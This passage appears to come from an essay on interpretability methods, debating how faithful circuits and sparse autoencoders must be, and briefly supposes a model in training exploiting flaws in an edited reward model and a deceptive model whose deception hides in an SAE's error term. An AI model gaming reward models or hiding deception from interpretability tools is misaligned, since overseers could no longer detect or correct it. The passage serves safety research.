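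uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso make the case for stricter standards. If people use circuits for guarantees or in safety-critical systems, they argue, the account has to hold on all inputs, because attackers and optimisation processes are good at finding exceptions. Suppose researchers edit a reward model, which scores another model's behaviour during training, to reflect human values better. The model in training might then find the unusual situations in which the edit fails.

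Much of this disagreement comes from considering different uses of SAEs. Partial fidelity is enough when a researcher uses an SAE to form a hypothesis and then tests that hypothesis on the original model, as with the discovery that GPT-2 Small tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". A poor reconstruction may hide good hypotheses or suggest bad ones, but the test can catch the bad ones.

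Finding no active feature for something doesn't show that it is absent. If no feature related to deception is active, the model may not be deceiving anyone, or the relevant information may be in the SAE's error term. Keeping error nodes makes the model's output exact but doesn't explain the information in them. To rule out that the error term holds this information, a researcher would need to know that the reconstruction preserves whatever the model uses to deceive, even on prompts that may look nothing like the SAE's training text. This would require uniform fidelity over a class that includes such prompts, and someone would still have to recognise the right features.
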